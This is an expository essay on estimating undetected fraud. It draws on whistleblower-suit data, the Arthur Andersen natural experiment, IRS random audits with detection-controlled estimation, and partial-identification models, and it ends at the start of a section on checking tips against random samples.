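chance of winning × whistleblower's share × expected recovery > their costs

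Suppose a whistleblower has a 50 percent chance of winning, would receive 20 percent of the recovery and faces costs of $100,000. The suit is worth filing only if a win would recover more than $1 million. A clinic that has overbilled by $200,000 would owe $600,000 in tripled damages, so unless penalties add a lot, nobody will sue. This is true even if the clinic would otherwise go on overbilling for decades, because the recovery depends on past losses. The suits that reach court therefore overrepresent frauds that have already cost the government a lot.

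A whistleblower suit goes under seal when it is filed. Leder-Luis obtained the Justice Department's records of completed whistleblower suits through a Freedom of Information Act request in 2018. They cover 5,967 suits filed since 1987, of which 3,269 concerned health care. The median health care suit took 964 days (2.6 years) to close. Coverage is thinner after 2012 because many newer suits were still under seal.

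The recent suits in these records are also unrepresentative, because only those that closed quickly appear there. Suppose that of 100 suits filed in one year, 36 will eventually recover money and 64 will not. Two years later, 9 of the 36 and 40 of the 64 have closed. A researcher who looks only at closed suits will find that 9 of 49, or 18 percent, recovered money, when the true figure is 36 percent. If successful suits closed faster than the others, the researcher would overestimate the share instead.

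Overall, only 35.7 percent of the health care suits brought in any money. The whistleblower, the judge or the Justice Department dismissed the rest. Leder-Luis points out that some good cases end because they cost too much to pursue, so these figures don't show that nearly two-thirds of whistleblowers were wrong. The department sometimes seeks dismissal partly for its own convenience. The law firm WilmerHale describes a case against the drug company Gilead in which the department announced that it would ask the court to dismiss the suit, both because it had investigated and found the claims unfounded and because it was concerned about the burden of producing documents and testimony.

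Settlement is also an imperfect filter, because a nervous defendant may pay to end a weak case. The median health care settlement was $1.5 million, but a few enormous settlements raised the mean to $22.7 million. Both figures leave out the suits that recovered nothing. When those are included, the total of $26.47 billion averages about $8.1 million per suit, and the median is zero.

The number of settled health care suits has stayed at around 75 a year since 1995. Annual recoveries from these suits rose from $80.6 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012. The 2012 total included a $1.5 billion settlement with GlaxoSmithKline over its alleged promotion of drugs for unapproved uses. The growth in recoveries therefore came from larger settlements.

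The department's records do not describe what the defendants allegedly did, so Leder-Luis had to search press releases and court documents, which are easiest to find for large, successful cases. His estimate of how much whistleblowers saved Medicare uses the largest cases for which he had data.

### Enforcement actions with and without whistleblowers

Call and colleagues studied US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law on corporate accounting, and looked for employees who had reported misconduct at the same firms. They found most of these employees in a set of 934 complaints filed with OSHA between 2002 and 2010 by people who said their firms had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. OSHA must pass such allegations to the SEC. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the study covered 658 actions, and 22.5 percent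 of them involved a whistleblower.

ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), from one of the researchers' universities, gives these averages for the penalties and prison terms:

| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the firm | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
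| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers urged caution about these amounts because a few huge cases distort the averages. Their estimate of the extra penalty on firms also fell between the early drafts and publication. *Benefits of whistleblower programs outweigh costs* (American University, 2014) put it at $92.88 million. A few months later, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) put it at $76.96 million. The published averages imply an extra penalty of about $22 million. The change may partly reflect a different sample, since the drafts went back to 1978.

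The findings on duration also changed. The 2015 draft found that cases with whistleblowers took about 10 months longer overall, while the published study found that regulators began proceedings sooner when whistleblowers were involved. According to CFO, discovery tended to be faster when the whistleblower came forward before the investigation, and proceedings tended to last longer when the whistleblower came forward after it had begun.

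The complaint came before any known investigation in only 13 of the 148 whistleblower cases. Whistleblowers may have come forward before an investigation in more cases than that, because employees complain to OSHA after they have spoken up and faced retaliation, and some in the other 135 cases may have told the SEC much earlier. The researchers also could not see whether regulators had used the information. A confidential tipster who suffered no retaliation might not appear in the data, in which case the action would count as one without a whistleblower.

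Rewards drawing whistleblowers to big cases probably explain little of the gap in penalties, because most of the complaints came before the Dodd-Frank program began paying. Even without rewards, people may be more willing to report worse frauds. The researchers adjusted for many signs of severity, including how widespread the wrongdoing was and how much the company cooperated. In the 2015 draft they also reweighted the cases so that those with and without whistleblowers were similar on the measured features, and the gap remained. But an employee may know that a fraud is unusually brazen in ways these measures don't capture.

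Even a perfect adjustment would not reveal the detection effect, because the study includes only misconduct that ended in enforcement. If 30 of 80 listed enforcement actions involved a whistleblower, investigators might have found all 30 by themselves, or none. The list and the penalties would be the same in either case, but the detection effect would be zero in the first and 30 in the second. The list also leaves out tips that led nowhere, so the 30 cases could have come from 300 tips or from 30,000.

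Comparing penalties can make a useful program look weak. Suppose investigators find 50 frauds with an average penalty of $20 million, and whistleblowers expose 30 small frauds that nobody else would have found, with an average penalty of $5 million. The whistleblowers increase the number of frauds caught by 60 percent, but the average penalty in their cases is only a quarter as large.

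## Arthur Andersen's collapse: estimating how much corporate fraud goes undetected

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen put some companies under much closer scrutiny than others, and researchers used the difference to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged that the SEC was looking into possible conflicts of interest in its partnerships, and within weeks Andersen was under suspicion too. The Justice Department indicted Andersen in March 2002 and won a conviction for obstruction of justice that June. Every Andersen client had to find a new auditor.

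Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated the collapse as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that sorts firms into comparable groups. The new auditors of Andersen's former clients had a strong reason to expose Andersen's mistakes before they could be blamed for them. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next Enron. A company already committing fraud was therefore more likely to be exposed if Andersen had been its auditor.

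### The estimator

Suppose that a share F of firms is committing fraud, and that F is the same among Andersen's former clients and everyone else. In ordinary conditions, someone catches a fraction d of these frauds, which is the detection rate. Among the former Andersen clients, the extra scrutiny catches a larger fraction, s. As shares of the firms in each group:

frauds revealed among other firms = F × d

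frauds revealed among former Andersen clients = F × s

Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes F, which nobody can observe:

ratio = d ÷ s

If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, s equals 1 and the ratio is the detection rate. For frauds that auditors exposed, the published totals imply 14 cases among 2,404 other firms (0.58 percent) and 7 among 353 former Andersen clients (1.98 percent), a ratio of 0.29.

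The scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so s is below 1 and the true detection rate, d = ratio × s, is lower than the ratio. If the ratio is 0.33 and the scrutiny caught 80 percent of frauds, the detection rate is about 0.26. That means nearly four frauds occur for each one detected, instead of three. This is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound.

There are good reasons to think s fell short. One cited estimate is that a quarter of the clients that switched audit firms kept their old audit partner, who took the account to the new firm. Enron also put the SEC and other auditors on alert at companies that had never hired Andersen, which raised detection at those companies too and pushed the ratio closer to 1.

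The study counts only frauds that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Managers who started a fraud before that date did not know Andersen was about to collapse, so the later scrutiny cannot have deterred them from starting. The comparison therefore separates detection from deterrence, while most data on fraud mix the two.

### Four measures of fraud

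The sample consists of US public companies with more than $750 million in assets. When the share price of a company this large drops sharply, specialist lawyers search its reports for misstatements to sue over, so a fraud that comes to light at one of these companies usually leads to a lawsuit.

Dyck and colleagues used four measures: securities fraud lawsuits in which an auditor exposed the problem, for example by resigning; restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts, excluding those for clerical errors; all securities fraud lawsuits; and SEC releases announcing accounting cases. The study gives the total number of cases and the ratio for each measure, from which the counts in each group can be calculated.

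| Measure | Other firms (2,404) | Former Andersen clients (353) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 14 (0.58%) | 7 (1.98%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 117 (4.87%) | 51 (14.45%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 48 (2.00%) | 15 (4.25%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting releases | 46 (1.91%) | 13 (3.68%) | 0.52 |

If the two groups had been alike, chance would have produced gaps this large less than 3 percent of the time for the first three measures and about 7 percent of the time for the SEC releases.

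The researchers think the ratios for lawsuits and SEC releases are too high, because s was lower for these cases. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for instance, for failing to disclose that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. A new auditor could check every ledger and never discover the price-fixing. The SEC had little to gain from cases that involved a defunct auditor. For their best estimate, the researchers therefore pooled only the auditor-exposed frauds and the restatements, which gave a detection rate of 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

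Combining the two measures reproduces the pooled figure. There are 131 cases among the other firms (5.45 percent) and 58 among the former Andersen clients (16.43 percent), and 5.45 ÷ 16.43 = 0.33. But 168 of these 189 cases are restatements, which the researchers acknowledge are not a measure of fraud. The finding that people normally catch one fraud in three is therefore mostly about restatements.

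The interval is probably also too narrow. It matches one calculated by treating all 189 cases as separate events, but a fraud that an auditor exposes often leads to a restatement, so some episodes may count twice.

The auditor measure is weak evidence by itself because it rests on only 21 cases. When the researchers left out communications and transport companies, its ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.59 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. That change implies that 47 Andersen clients in that industry accounted for four of the seven frauds. The restatement ratio was much steadier, staying between 0.31 and 0.37 whichever industry they left out.

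Among 7,553 smaller companies, the restatement ratio was 0.42, but the ratio for lawsuits fell to 0.29. The researchers conclude that more fraud goes undetected at small companies. The frauds may also have come to light without anyone suing, since small companies have less money to pay lawyers. Only 0.5 percent of the small firms outside Andersen's client list faced such a lawsuit, compared with 2 percent of the large ones.

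### Whether Andersen's clients were worse to begin with

If Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other firms, more would have surfaced among them even under ordinary scrutiny. If they committed k times as much, the true detection rate is k times the estimate. With k = 1.5, an estimate of one third means a true rate of one half.

Andersen's reputation makes this worry natural, although its conviction was for obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and the Supreme Court later overturned it unanimously. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other large firms in 1998–2000, before the scandal. Auditors had exposed fraud at 1.9 percent of Andersen's clients and 2.0 percent of the others. Securities lawsuits (7.0 against 8.5 percent) and SEC releases (3.5 against 4.6 percent) were also slightly less common among Andersen's clients, while restatements were more common (16.4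 against 13.7 percent). None of these differences was statistically significant. But the best estimate depends mostly on restatements, and if the gap in restatements was real, k is about 1.2 and the restatement ratio rises from 0.34 to 0.40.

Comparing caught frauds can't show whether Andersen's clients committed more fraud, because the number caught depends on both the number committed and the chance of detection (R = V × p). If Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients may have committed more fraud but been caught less often, leaving the number of caught frauds the same. The researchers therefore also compared scores that estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's own accounts, and Andersen's clients scored no worse. An earlier study had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, than among clients of its rivals' offices there.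 Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference when they matched Andersen's clients in Texas with similar clients of other large auditors.

They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratio was 0.98 for SEC releases and 1.12 for restatements, so the two groups looked similar on those measures. It was 0.63 for lawsuits, so former Andersen clients still faced more of them. The lawsuit ratio is based on about ten former clients and could be due to chance or to a lasting tendency for these companies to attract lawsuits.

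The detection rate covers frauds that surfaced within about two years, and some frauds at other firms may have surfaced after 2003. If the scrutiny of former Andersen clients had only revealed frauds sooner, those clients should have had noticeably fewer discoveries than other firms in 2004–2006. They had slightly fewer restatements but no fewer discoveries of other kinds, so most of the extra discoveries were probably frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

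### From one in three to one in ten

The researchers estimated the prevalence of fraud by dividing the rate of detected fraud by the detection rate. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that eventually came to light. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.332 gives 10.2 percent. Dividing by the ends of the interval, 0.24 and 0.45, gives about 14 and 7.5 percent, in line with the published range of 7 to 14 percent.

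| Measure | Firms per year with misconduct that surfaced | Prevalence, using the measure's own ratio | Prevalence, using 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 0.81% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| SEC accounting releases | 2.64% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 3.39% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Restatements | 13.46% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The 10 percent figure applies a detection rate from accounting problems to lawsuits of every kind. In earlier data from the same researchers, 35 percent of securities frauds were failures to disclose some other legal violation, as at Sotheby's. Applying the 0.33 detection rate to these frauds assumes that people normally catch them as often as accounting frauds, which the experiment can't test. With the detection rate estimated from the lawsuits themselves, the estimated prevalence is 7.2 percent.

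The estimate is also an average over a boom and a bust. The same calculation gives 14.6 percent for 2000–2001 and 7.0 percent for the last part of the period. Dyck and colleagues warn against concluding from the restatements that 41 percent of large companies commit severe misreporting each year, because many restatements are inconsequential.

Some other methods give similar prevalence estimates, though they measure different things. Before 2005, hardly anyone knew that companies were backdating stock options to days when the share price was low. Researchers later searched old records and found suspiciously well-timed grants to chief executives at about 12 percent of firms. In a survey, 169 finance chiefs estimated that about 18 percent of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. But the question concerned manipulation within accounting rules, so the survey is weak evidence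 about fraud. A model of chief executives' behavior gives a much higher figure, with 73 percent manipulating their accounts.

### Settled allegations

Nobody proved fraud in court in any of the lawsuits behind the 10 percent figure. Companies settle these cases before a verdict because the insurance that covers executives stops paying if a court convicts them. The cases are mostly private lawsuits about misleading statements, although *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, an article from Dyck's own university, the University of Toronto, describes them as SEC prosecutions for insider trading. To remove frivolous lawsuits, the researchers excluded cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million.

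Those filters can't remove every weak case. Weak cases may have been more common among former Andersen clients, because a company linked to Enron's auditor had a reason to settle rather than face a jury. If 4 of the 15 lawsuits against former Andersen clients had no fraud behind them, the remaining 11 would represent 3.1 percent of those firms. The ratio would rise from 0.47 to 0.64, and prevalence would fall from 7.2 to 5.3 percent.

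Restatements have the same problem. A nervous new auditor may insist on correcting a judgment call that another auditor would have let stand. If 15 of the 51 restatements at former Andersen clients happened for this reason, the restatement ratio rises from 0.34 to 0.48.

This objection is more serious than incomplete scrutiny because allegations based on suspicion alone would make the estimate of hidden fraud too high rather than too low. The estimate is a lower bound only if the frauds that stayed hidden at former Andersen clients outnumber the unfounded allegations against them, and nobody knows either number.

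Later work also reports the 10 percent figure inconsistently. *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected* gives it as a minimum, while *Corporate Fraud and the Consequences of Securities Class Action Litigation* cites the same study for "up to 10%" of large firms.

### Earlier versions of the estimate

The estimated chance that a company engages in fraud in a given year fell by about a third over a decade of revisions. It was 14.5 percent in an abstract reproduced in FinanceProfessorBlog's *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2013) and 15 percent in a working paper of the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014). A 2021 version gave 11 percent, and the published study gives 10 percent.

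The 2014 draft used only auditor-exposed frauds for its main detection rate and counted discoveries through 2006. Auditors exposed frauds at 0.57 percent of other firms and 2.17 percent of former Andersen clients, for a detection rate of 0.267. The researchers then divided 4.0 percent, which included an allowance for frauds that had yet to surface, by 0.267 to get 15 percent.

The detection rate and the share of firms with frauds that surfaced both changed between the draft and the published paper. Dividing the draft's share, 4.0 percent, by the published detection rate gives 12 percent. The published share, 3.39 percent, lowers the estimate further, to 10 percent.

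The draft also showed more clearly than the published study how much the prevalence estimate depends on frauds that don't involve accounting. If people catch every such fraud, which the researchers considered unrealistic, the estimate falls from 15 to 7.6 percent. With the detection rate from SEC accounting releases instead, it is 5.5 percent. The published study has no equivalent calculation, although it too applies an accounting-based detection rate to all securities fraud.

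### What the hidden fraud costs

Dyck and colleagues go on to estimate what fraud costs shareholders. They take the loss from a detected fraud, 25 percent of the company's market value, from earlier research on the damage to companies' reputations. For an undetected fraud they use 10.9 percent, the amount by which shares in companies with suspicious accounts lagged other shares over a year. The weighted average is

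0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% = 15.6%

With 10 percent of firms committing fraud, the estimated loss is 1.6 percent of the market value of all US public companies each year. That was $254 billion in 2004 and $830 billion in 2021. The increase reflects stock market growth, because the 2021 figure assumes fraud was as common as it had been around the turn of the century.

The annual figure also seems to count some losses more than once. A company loses 25 percent of its value once, when its fraud comes to light, but if the fraud lasts two years, the company is counted among the 10 percent in both years. The 2014 draft allowed for this by dividing its total by the average length of a fraud, 1.67 years, but the published study does not. Spreading only the one-time loss over 1.67 years would reduce the 2004 cost to about $200 billion.

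The 10.9 percent figure is even less reliable. Companies with suspicious accounts may have weak businesses, and some would have done badly without any fraud. The total also leaves out losses to lenders, employees and suppliers, as well as gains to competitors who pick up a disgraced company's customers, so it isn't an estimate of the cost to society.

The researchers use the figure to estimate how effective the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have to be to justify its cost. Companies spent about $19.9 billion a year complying with it. Reducing the share of firms committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent would save $25 billion, so a fall of less than one percentage point would cover that cost. If the one-time losses are spread over time, a fall of one percentage point would save just under $20 billion, about the same as the cost of compliance. The researchers do not claim that the law reduced fraud by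 that much.

### A denominator for whistleblower programs

The detection rate is useful for evaluating a whistleblower program because it lets evaluators estimate total fraud from the number of frauds caught. The 2014 draft counted an average of 1,748 large public companies a year. If 3.39 percent of them are committing a fraud that will surface, about 59 companies will be caught. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.33 gives about 178 companies committing fraud, 119 of which will never be caught.

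Suppose 59 frauds have been caught and a whistleblower program exposes ten more. The number of caught frauds rises by 17 percent. If the detection rate without the program is about one third, those ten cases are only 8 percent of the frauds that would have stayed hidden. If the rate is 0.47, there are about 126 frauds, 67 of them hidden, and the same ten cases are 15 percent of the hidden frauds. An evaluator should therefore report the result for several detection rates.

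The estimate does not measure what any whistleblower program achieved. The one-third figure combines frauds detected by auditors, journalists, short sellers, regulators and employees, so it would be the same whether employees detected most of them or almost none. It also covers only frauds that extra attention from outsiders could uncover. Employees may know about other misconduct, such as price fixing, that new auditors are unlikely to find.

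The data are also two decades old. They predate the SEC's whistleblower program, so they would be a good baseline if someone could measure the detection rate again in the same way. That would take another event that exposed hundreds of companies to unexpected scrutiny, and the new rate would still reflect every other change in enforcement since 2005.

The 2014 draft came closer to testing the effect of rewards. As a check on the Andersen result, Dyck and colleagues compared companies under ordinary conditions with companies where many potential detectors had strong incentives or opportunities to find fraud. They estimated a detection rate of about 22 percent and a fraud prevalence of 18 percent, and a model that jointly estimated fraud and detection gave similar numbers. One incentive was the money employees could earn from qui tam suits. Detection was significantly more likely in industries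 where such suits are common, even after they adjusted for company size, performance and other features. But those industries also do more business with the government, whose own auditors and investigators may explain part of the difference.

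## The US tax gap: correcting audits for what the auditors miss

Dyck and colleagues could compare ordinary scrutiny with extra scrutiny only because Arthur Andersen happened to collapse. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, can audit randomly chosen tax returns at any time. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people and businesses owe in tax and what they pay voluntarily and on time.

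The latest official estimate of the tax gap, released in October 2024, is $696 billion for tax year 2022, or about 15 percent of all tax owed (IRS 2024). *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, by the agency's former chief data officer, Barry Johnson, divides it into $539 billion that taxpayers left off returns they filed on time, $94 billion that they reported but did not pay on time, and $63 billion from people who did not file on time. The IRS expects to collect about $90 billion eventually, which leaves a net gap of $606 billion.

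The agency can calculate the second amount from its own records, because it knows what taxpayers reported and what they paid. Underreporting is much harder to measure, since a return that leaves out income can look just like an honest one.

### Random audits as a benchmark

Most IRS audits are a poor guide to how common underreporting is because the agency picks returns that look suspicious. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 returns understate income. The IRS audits the 500 most suspicious and finds that 200 of them, or 40 percent, understate income. Applying that rate to all 10,000 returns would give an estimate of 4,000, four times the true number. An audit of 500 random returns would find about 50, which scales up to about 1,000.

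The IRS calls its random audits the National Research Program. The IRS samples some kinds of returns more heavily than others and weights the results to correct for this. For example, if it audits one in 100 high-income returns and one in 10,000 ordinary returns, each audited high-income return represents 100 returns and each audited ordinary return represents 10,000.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) used these audits to study the 21.5 million taxpayers who reported income from a business they own alone. About 65 percent underreported that income, by an average of $13,500. Another 28 percent reported it correctly, and 7.5 percent overreported it, by an average of $3,500. A program that relied on tips would be unlikely to find the overreporters, since few people report others for paying too much tax.

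Random audits measure all noncompliance, including honest mistakes, and the IRS lacks the data to separate mistakes from deliberate evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) tries to estimate fraud alone, using simulations that combine IRS fraud cases, possible fraud within the tax gap, and evasion in the shadow economy (business that people purposely hide from the government). It put the annual loss between $116 billion and $304 billion, or 2 to 6 percent of the tax owed. According to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*, the head of the IRS objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad and included common kinds of noncompliance.

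### The size of the correction

The IRS randomly selects the returns it examines, but examiners still miss some unreported income, so the IRS adds an estimate of what they missed. GAO published the figures with and without this correction for 2014–2016, the latest years for which the IRS has a full estimate. The main categories of underreporting by individuals were as follows, in billions of dollars a year.

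| Category | Found by examiners | After the correction | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business income | 48 | 130 | 2.7 |
| Other income | 21 | 60 | 2.9 |
| Credits | 38 | 42 | 1.1 |
| Deductions | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| All individual underreporting | 145 | 278 | 1.9 |

The correction adds $133 billion, more than a quarter of the $496 billion total tax gap for those years. Nearly all of it concerns income. The IRS estimates the income that examiners missed, adds it to what they found and recalculates the tax, so credits and deductions change little. Within business income, the amount for partnerships and similar entities rose from $6 billion to $25 billion.

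The IRS projected the 2022 figure from earlier estimates and did not measure underreporting again. It assumed that taxpayers misreported each kind of income at the same rate as in 2014–2016 and scaled up the amounts to match growth in what they reported (*Tax Gap Projections Methodology*, 2024). For large corporations, the rate comes from audits of tax years 2005–2011. The $200 billion increase in the gap between 2014–2016 and 2022 is therefore not evidence that taxpayers became less honest.

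This matters when using the tax gap to judge a policy. If a new program had halved evasion in 2020, people would have reported more income, and the underreporting estimate for 2022 would not have fallen, because it would have done so only if they had reported less. The IRS would need new random audits to detect the improvement. An update covering 2023 was due in fall 2025, but Johnson describes it as delayed, and GAO's fraud report still used 2022 as the latest available year in September 2026.

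### Detection-controlled estimation

The correction uses detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein set out in a 1990 paper of that name. The method treats every audit result as depending on both whether the taxpayer broke the rules and whether the examiner noticed.

The analyst first writes an equation for the chance that a taxpayer commits a violation, F(x), where x stands for features of the return, such as the type of business. A second equation gives the chance that an examiner detects a violation if there is one, G(z), where z stands for whatever affects detection, including which examiner had the case. Then:

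chance that an audit finds a violation = F(x) × G(z)

chance that an audit finds nothing = 1 − F(x) × G(z)

The second line covers both honest taxpayers and dishonest ones whose violations the examiner missed. The analyst then searches for the F and G that make the observed pattern of findings and clean audits most likely.

The method needs something that affects detection but not the violation itself. If examiners find more violations at restaurants than at dental practices, restaurants may cheat more or their cheating may be easier to spot, and more audits by the same examiners would not show which. The choice of examiner can help because taxpayers file their returns before they know who will audit them. If two examiners receive comparable returns and one finds twice as many violations, the difference must come from the examiners.

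### A strict examiner and a lax one

Suppose the IRS randomly assigns 200 restaurant returns to each of two examiners. The strict examiner finds underreporting in 60 returns (30 percent) and the lax examiner in 30 (15 percent). Each row below fits these results exactly.

| Returns that understate income | Share the strict examiner catches | Share the lax examiner catches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 50% |
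| 40% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 25% |

The audits show that the strict examiner is twice as good at finding violations and that at least 30 percent of the returns contain one, but not which row is correct. Dyck and colleagues had the same problem, because they did not know how much fraud the extra scrutiny had missed.

According to GAO, the IRS raises each examiner's findings to the level that a hypothetical "best" examiner would have reached. In the example, this amounts to choosing the first row, which gives an estimate of 120 dishonest returns out of 400. The two examiners found 90, so the correction multiplies their findings by 1.33.

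An analyst can try to estimate the violations that even the best examiner misses by assuming a shape for the equations. Suppose the strict examiner finds more violations as restaurants take more of their revenue in cash, but the rate levels off at 50 percent, even among restaurants that take only cash. If nearly all owners of cash-only restaurants cheat, the strict examiner misses about half of their violations, and the third row is correct. But the rate would also level off at 50 percent if the strict examiner caught every violation and half of these owners were honest. Which explanation the analyst accepts depends on the assumed shape of F.

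A second audit of the same returns would be better evidence. Suppose the lax examiner also checked the strict examiner's 200 returns and again found 30 violations. If the strict examiner catches everything, all 30 would be among the 60 already found. If 120 of the returns contain a violation and each examiner's misses are unrelated to the other's, only about 15 of the 30 would be among those 60. The overlap would help show which row is right. IRS officials told GAO that they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, which makes such a field test difficult.

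### Why the correction could be wrong in either direction

If every examiner misses a certain kind of evasion, the correction leaves it out too. The IRS considers this a risk for partnerships and offshore accounts, where even its best examiners may not find everything. It has some evidence of this from a pilot in which two groups independently reviewed a sample of returns with income above $30 million. One group specialized in very wealthy taxpayers, and the other came from the division that normally does the random audits. According to GAO, in the early results the specialists generally identified different potential issues. GAO concluded that the estimate may leave out what only the specialists would notice.

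The correction for undetected underreporting is too large if the strictest examiners are sometimes mistaken. Suppose two examiners each audit 200 similar returns, and the strict one finds underreporting on 60 while the lax one finds it on 30. If 20 of the strict examiner's findings would not survive an appeal and all of the lax examiner's are sound, the true rate of underreporting is 20 percent, and the lax examiner catches three quarters of it. An analyst who used the strict examiner as the benchmark would put the rate at 30 percent and wrongly conclude that the lax examiner misses half. The IRS assumes that its examiners' findings do not overstate what taxpayers owe, although it acknowledges that the amount can shrink after appeals and lawsuits.

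If managers send the most suspicious returns to the most experienced staff, those staff will find more violations even if they are no better at detecting them. The IRS adjusts for differences among returns, but only for those it records.

The method also needs enough audits per examiner, generally at least 15 returns with the same type of income. The IRS audited about 45,000 random returns for tax year 2001 and about 14,200 for 2015, but expects to audit only about 4,000 a year from now on. Its officials told GAO that they may have to supplement the sample with older audits or ordinary ones, which would bring back some of the selection bias that random audits avoid.

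GAO mainly complained that nobody at the IRS had studied why examiners miss so much, or whether the correction reflects real evasion or a flaw in the method. Officials in the division that does the audits were unfamiliar with the method, even though it implies that their examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting. The IRS agreed to investigate.

### From unpaid tax to nuclear safety

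Feinstein applied the same approach to Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). The violation is a breach of safety rules at a plant, and the detection equation models whether an inspector notices it. A plant with a clean record may be safe or may have had a lax inspector.

The estimate would help a regulator decide where to send its best inspectors, because a ranking of plants by recorded violations could make a well-inspected plant look worse than a more dangerous one that nobody has examined closely. Tax examiners can measure every violation in dollars, but a count of plant violations gives a missing signature the same weight as a faulty cooling valve unless the analyst separates them by severity. Feinstein's study also covered abnormal occurrences, the Commission's term for events significant to public health or safety,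 which are closer to the harm the rules exist to prevent.

### Corporate fraud without random audits

Researchers who study corporate fraud see only the companies that someone caught. They have neither random audits nor a list of examiners. Even so, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) and later Wang (2013) tried to separate fraud from detection with two equations.

Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014) explain Wang's model in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*. Each company has two hidden scores, one for its tendency to commit fraud and one for its exposure to detection. Both depend on the company's features plus an element of chance. A company commits fraud if the first score is above zero, and is caught if the second is too. A researcher sees only whether a company both committed fraud and was caught. The two chance elements may be related.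 For example, reckless managers might cheat more and also hide it badly.

Estimating the model requires at least one variable that belongs only in the fraud equation and another that belongs only in the detection equation. Deterrence makes these difficult to find. Heavy press coverage makes detection more likely, but managers who know that journalists are watching may behave better, so it belongs in both equations. A better candidate for the detection equation is a wave of lawsuits against a company's industry that began after the fraud did, because managers could not have foreseen it. For the fraud equation, one candidate is pay tied to the share price, which may tempt managers to cheat, but it may also lead investors to look more closely at the accounts.

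The researcher must also assume that the features add up in a simple way, that the random factors follow a bell curve and that nobody accuses an honest company. The last assumption is doubtful for settled lawsuits, such as those in the Andersen study.

Researchers can use the model to draw separate conclusions about fraud and detection. Dyck and colleagues cite Wang, Winton and Yu's finding that companies start more frauds in booms, when monitoring is weaker and managers gain more from cheating.

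Hahn and colleagues tested Wang's model on 2,000 simulated companies whose true chance of cheating they knew. Wang's model was more accurate than their own method when the simulation matched its assumptions, but it was badly wrong when they replaced the simple relationships with wavy ones. Their method did better there, but they had given it the correct equation for detection, which no researcher has in practice. They acknowledge that their method could have been far off with the wrong equation.

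### How little the data settle

Hahn and colleagues' own method starts with 25,889 yearly records from 6,641 profitable US companies between 2004 and 2010. The SEC issued an accounting enforcement release for about 0.5 percent of these records. As in the Andersen study, dividing this figure by the detection rate gives prevalence, which is 0.5 percent if the SEC catches every case and 100 percent if it catches only one in 200. The data are consistent with both, and more years of the same data would make the 0.5 percent figure more precise without ruling out either. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data can narrow the answer to a range but not to one value.

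To narrow the range, the three statisticians assumed an average detection rate of 30 percent and limited how likely any single company could be to cheat. They tried eight versions with different settings, and the estimated share of companies engaging in accounting misconduct never exceeded 15 percent.

Dividing 0.5 by 0.3 gives a prevalence of only 1.7 percent, so the 15 percent ceiling may look high. One reason for the gap is that detection varies among companies. Suppose the SEC catches 55 percent of cheats in one half of the market and 5 percent in the other, so that the average is still 30 percent. If it catches 0.5 percent of companies in each half, prevalence is 0.9 percent in the first half and 10 percent in the second, or about 5.5 percent overall. Estimating prevalence therefore requires knowing how detection varies as well as its average, and the companies that are hardest to catch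 affect the estimate most.

The results for particular kinds of company are just as sensitive to the assumptions. Under the first set of assumptions, companies with more cash appeared less likely to cheat. When the researchers then assumed that spare cash makes misconduct harder to detect, those companies appeared more likely to cheat.

Some of their assumptions rule out using the model to evaluate whistleblower rewards. They assumed that detection is about twice as likely in industries where employees can earn money from qui tam suits. This was a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence that rewards double detection. They also chose the effect of time so that estimated cheating stayed roughly constant from year to year, which would hide any real decline.

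Hahn and colleagues note that their ceiling agrees with an early version of the Andersen study, which put prevalence between about 5 and 15 percent. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both used a detection rate of around 30 percent, and as Hahn and colleagues point out, methods that start from similar assumptions will reach similar conclusions. The Andersen study had evidence for its rate, so it is the better reason to believe the result.

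### Checking tips against a random sample

Like ordinary tax audits, tips are not a random sample, though with tips the people who report, not the agency, select the cases. More tips don't fix this, because even a million tips from large companies would reveal little about misconduct at small ones.

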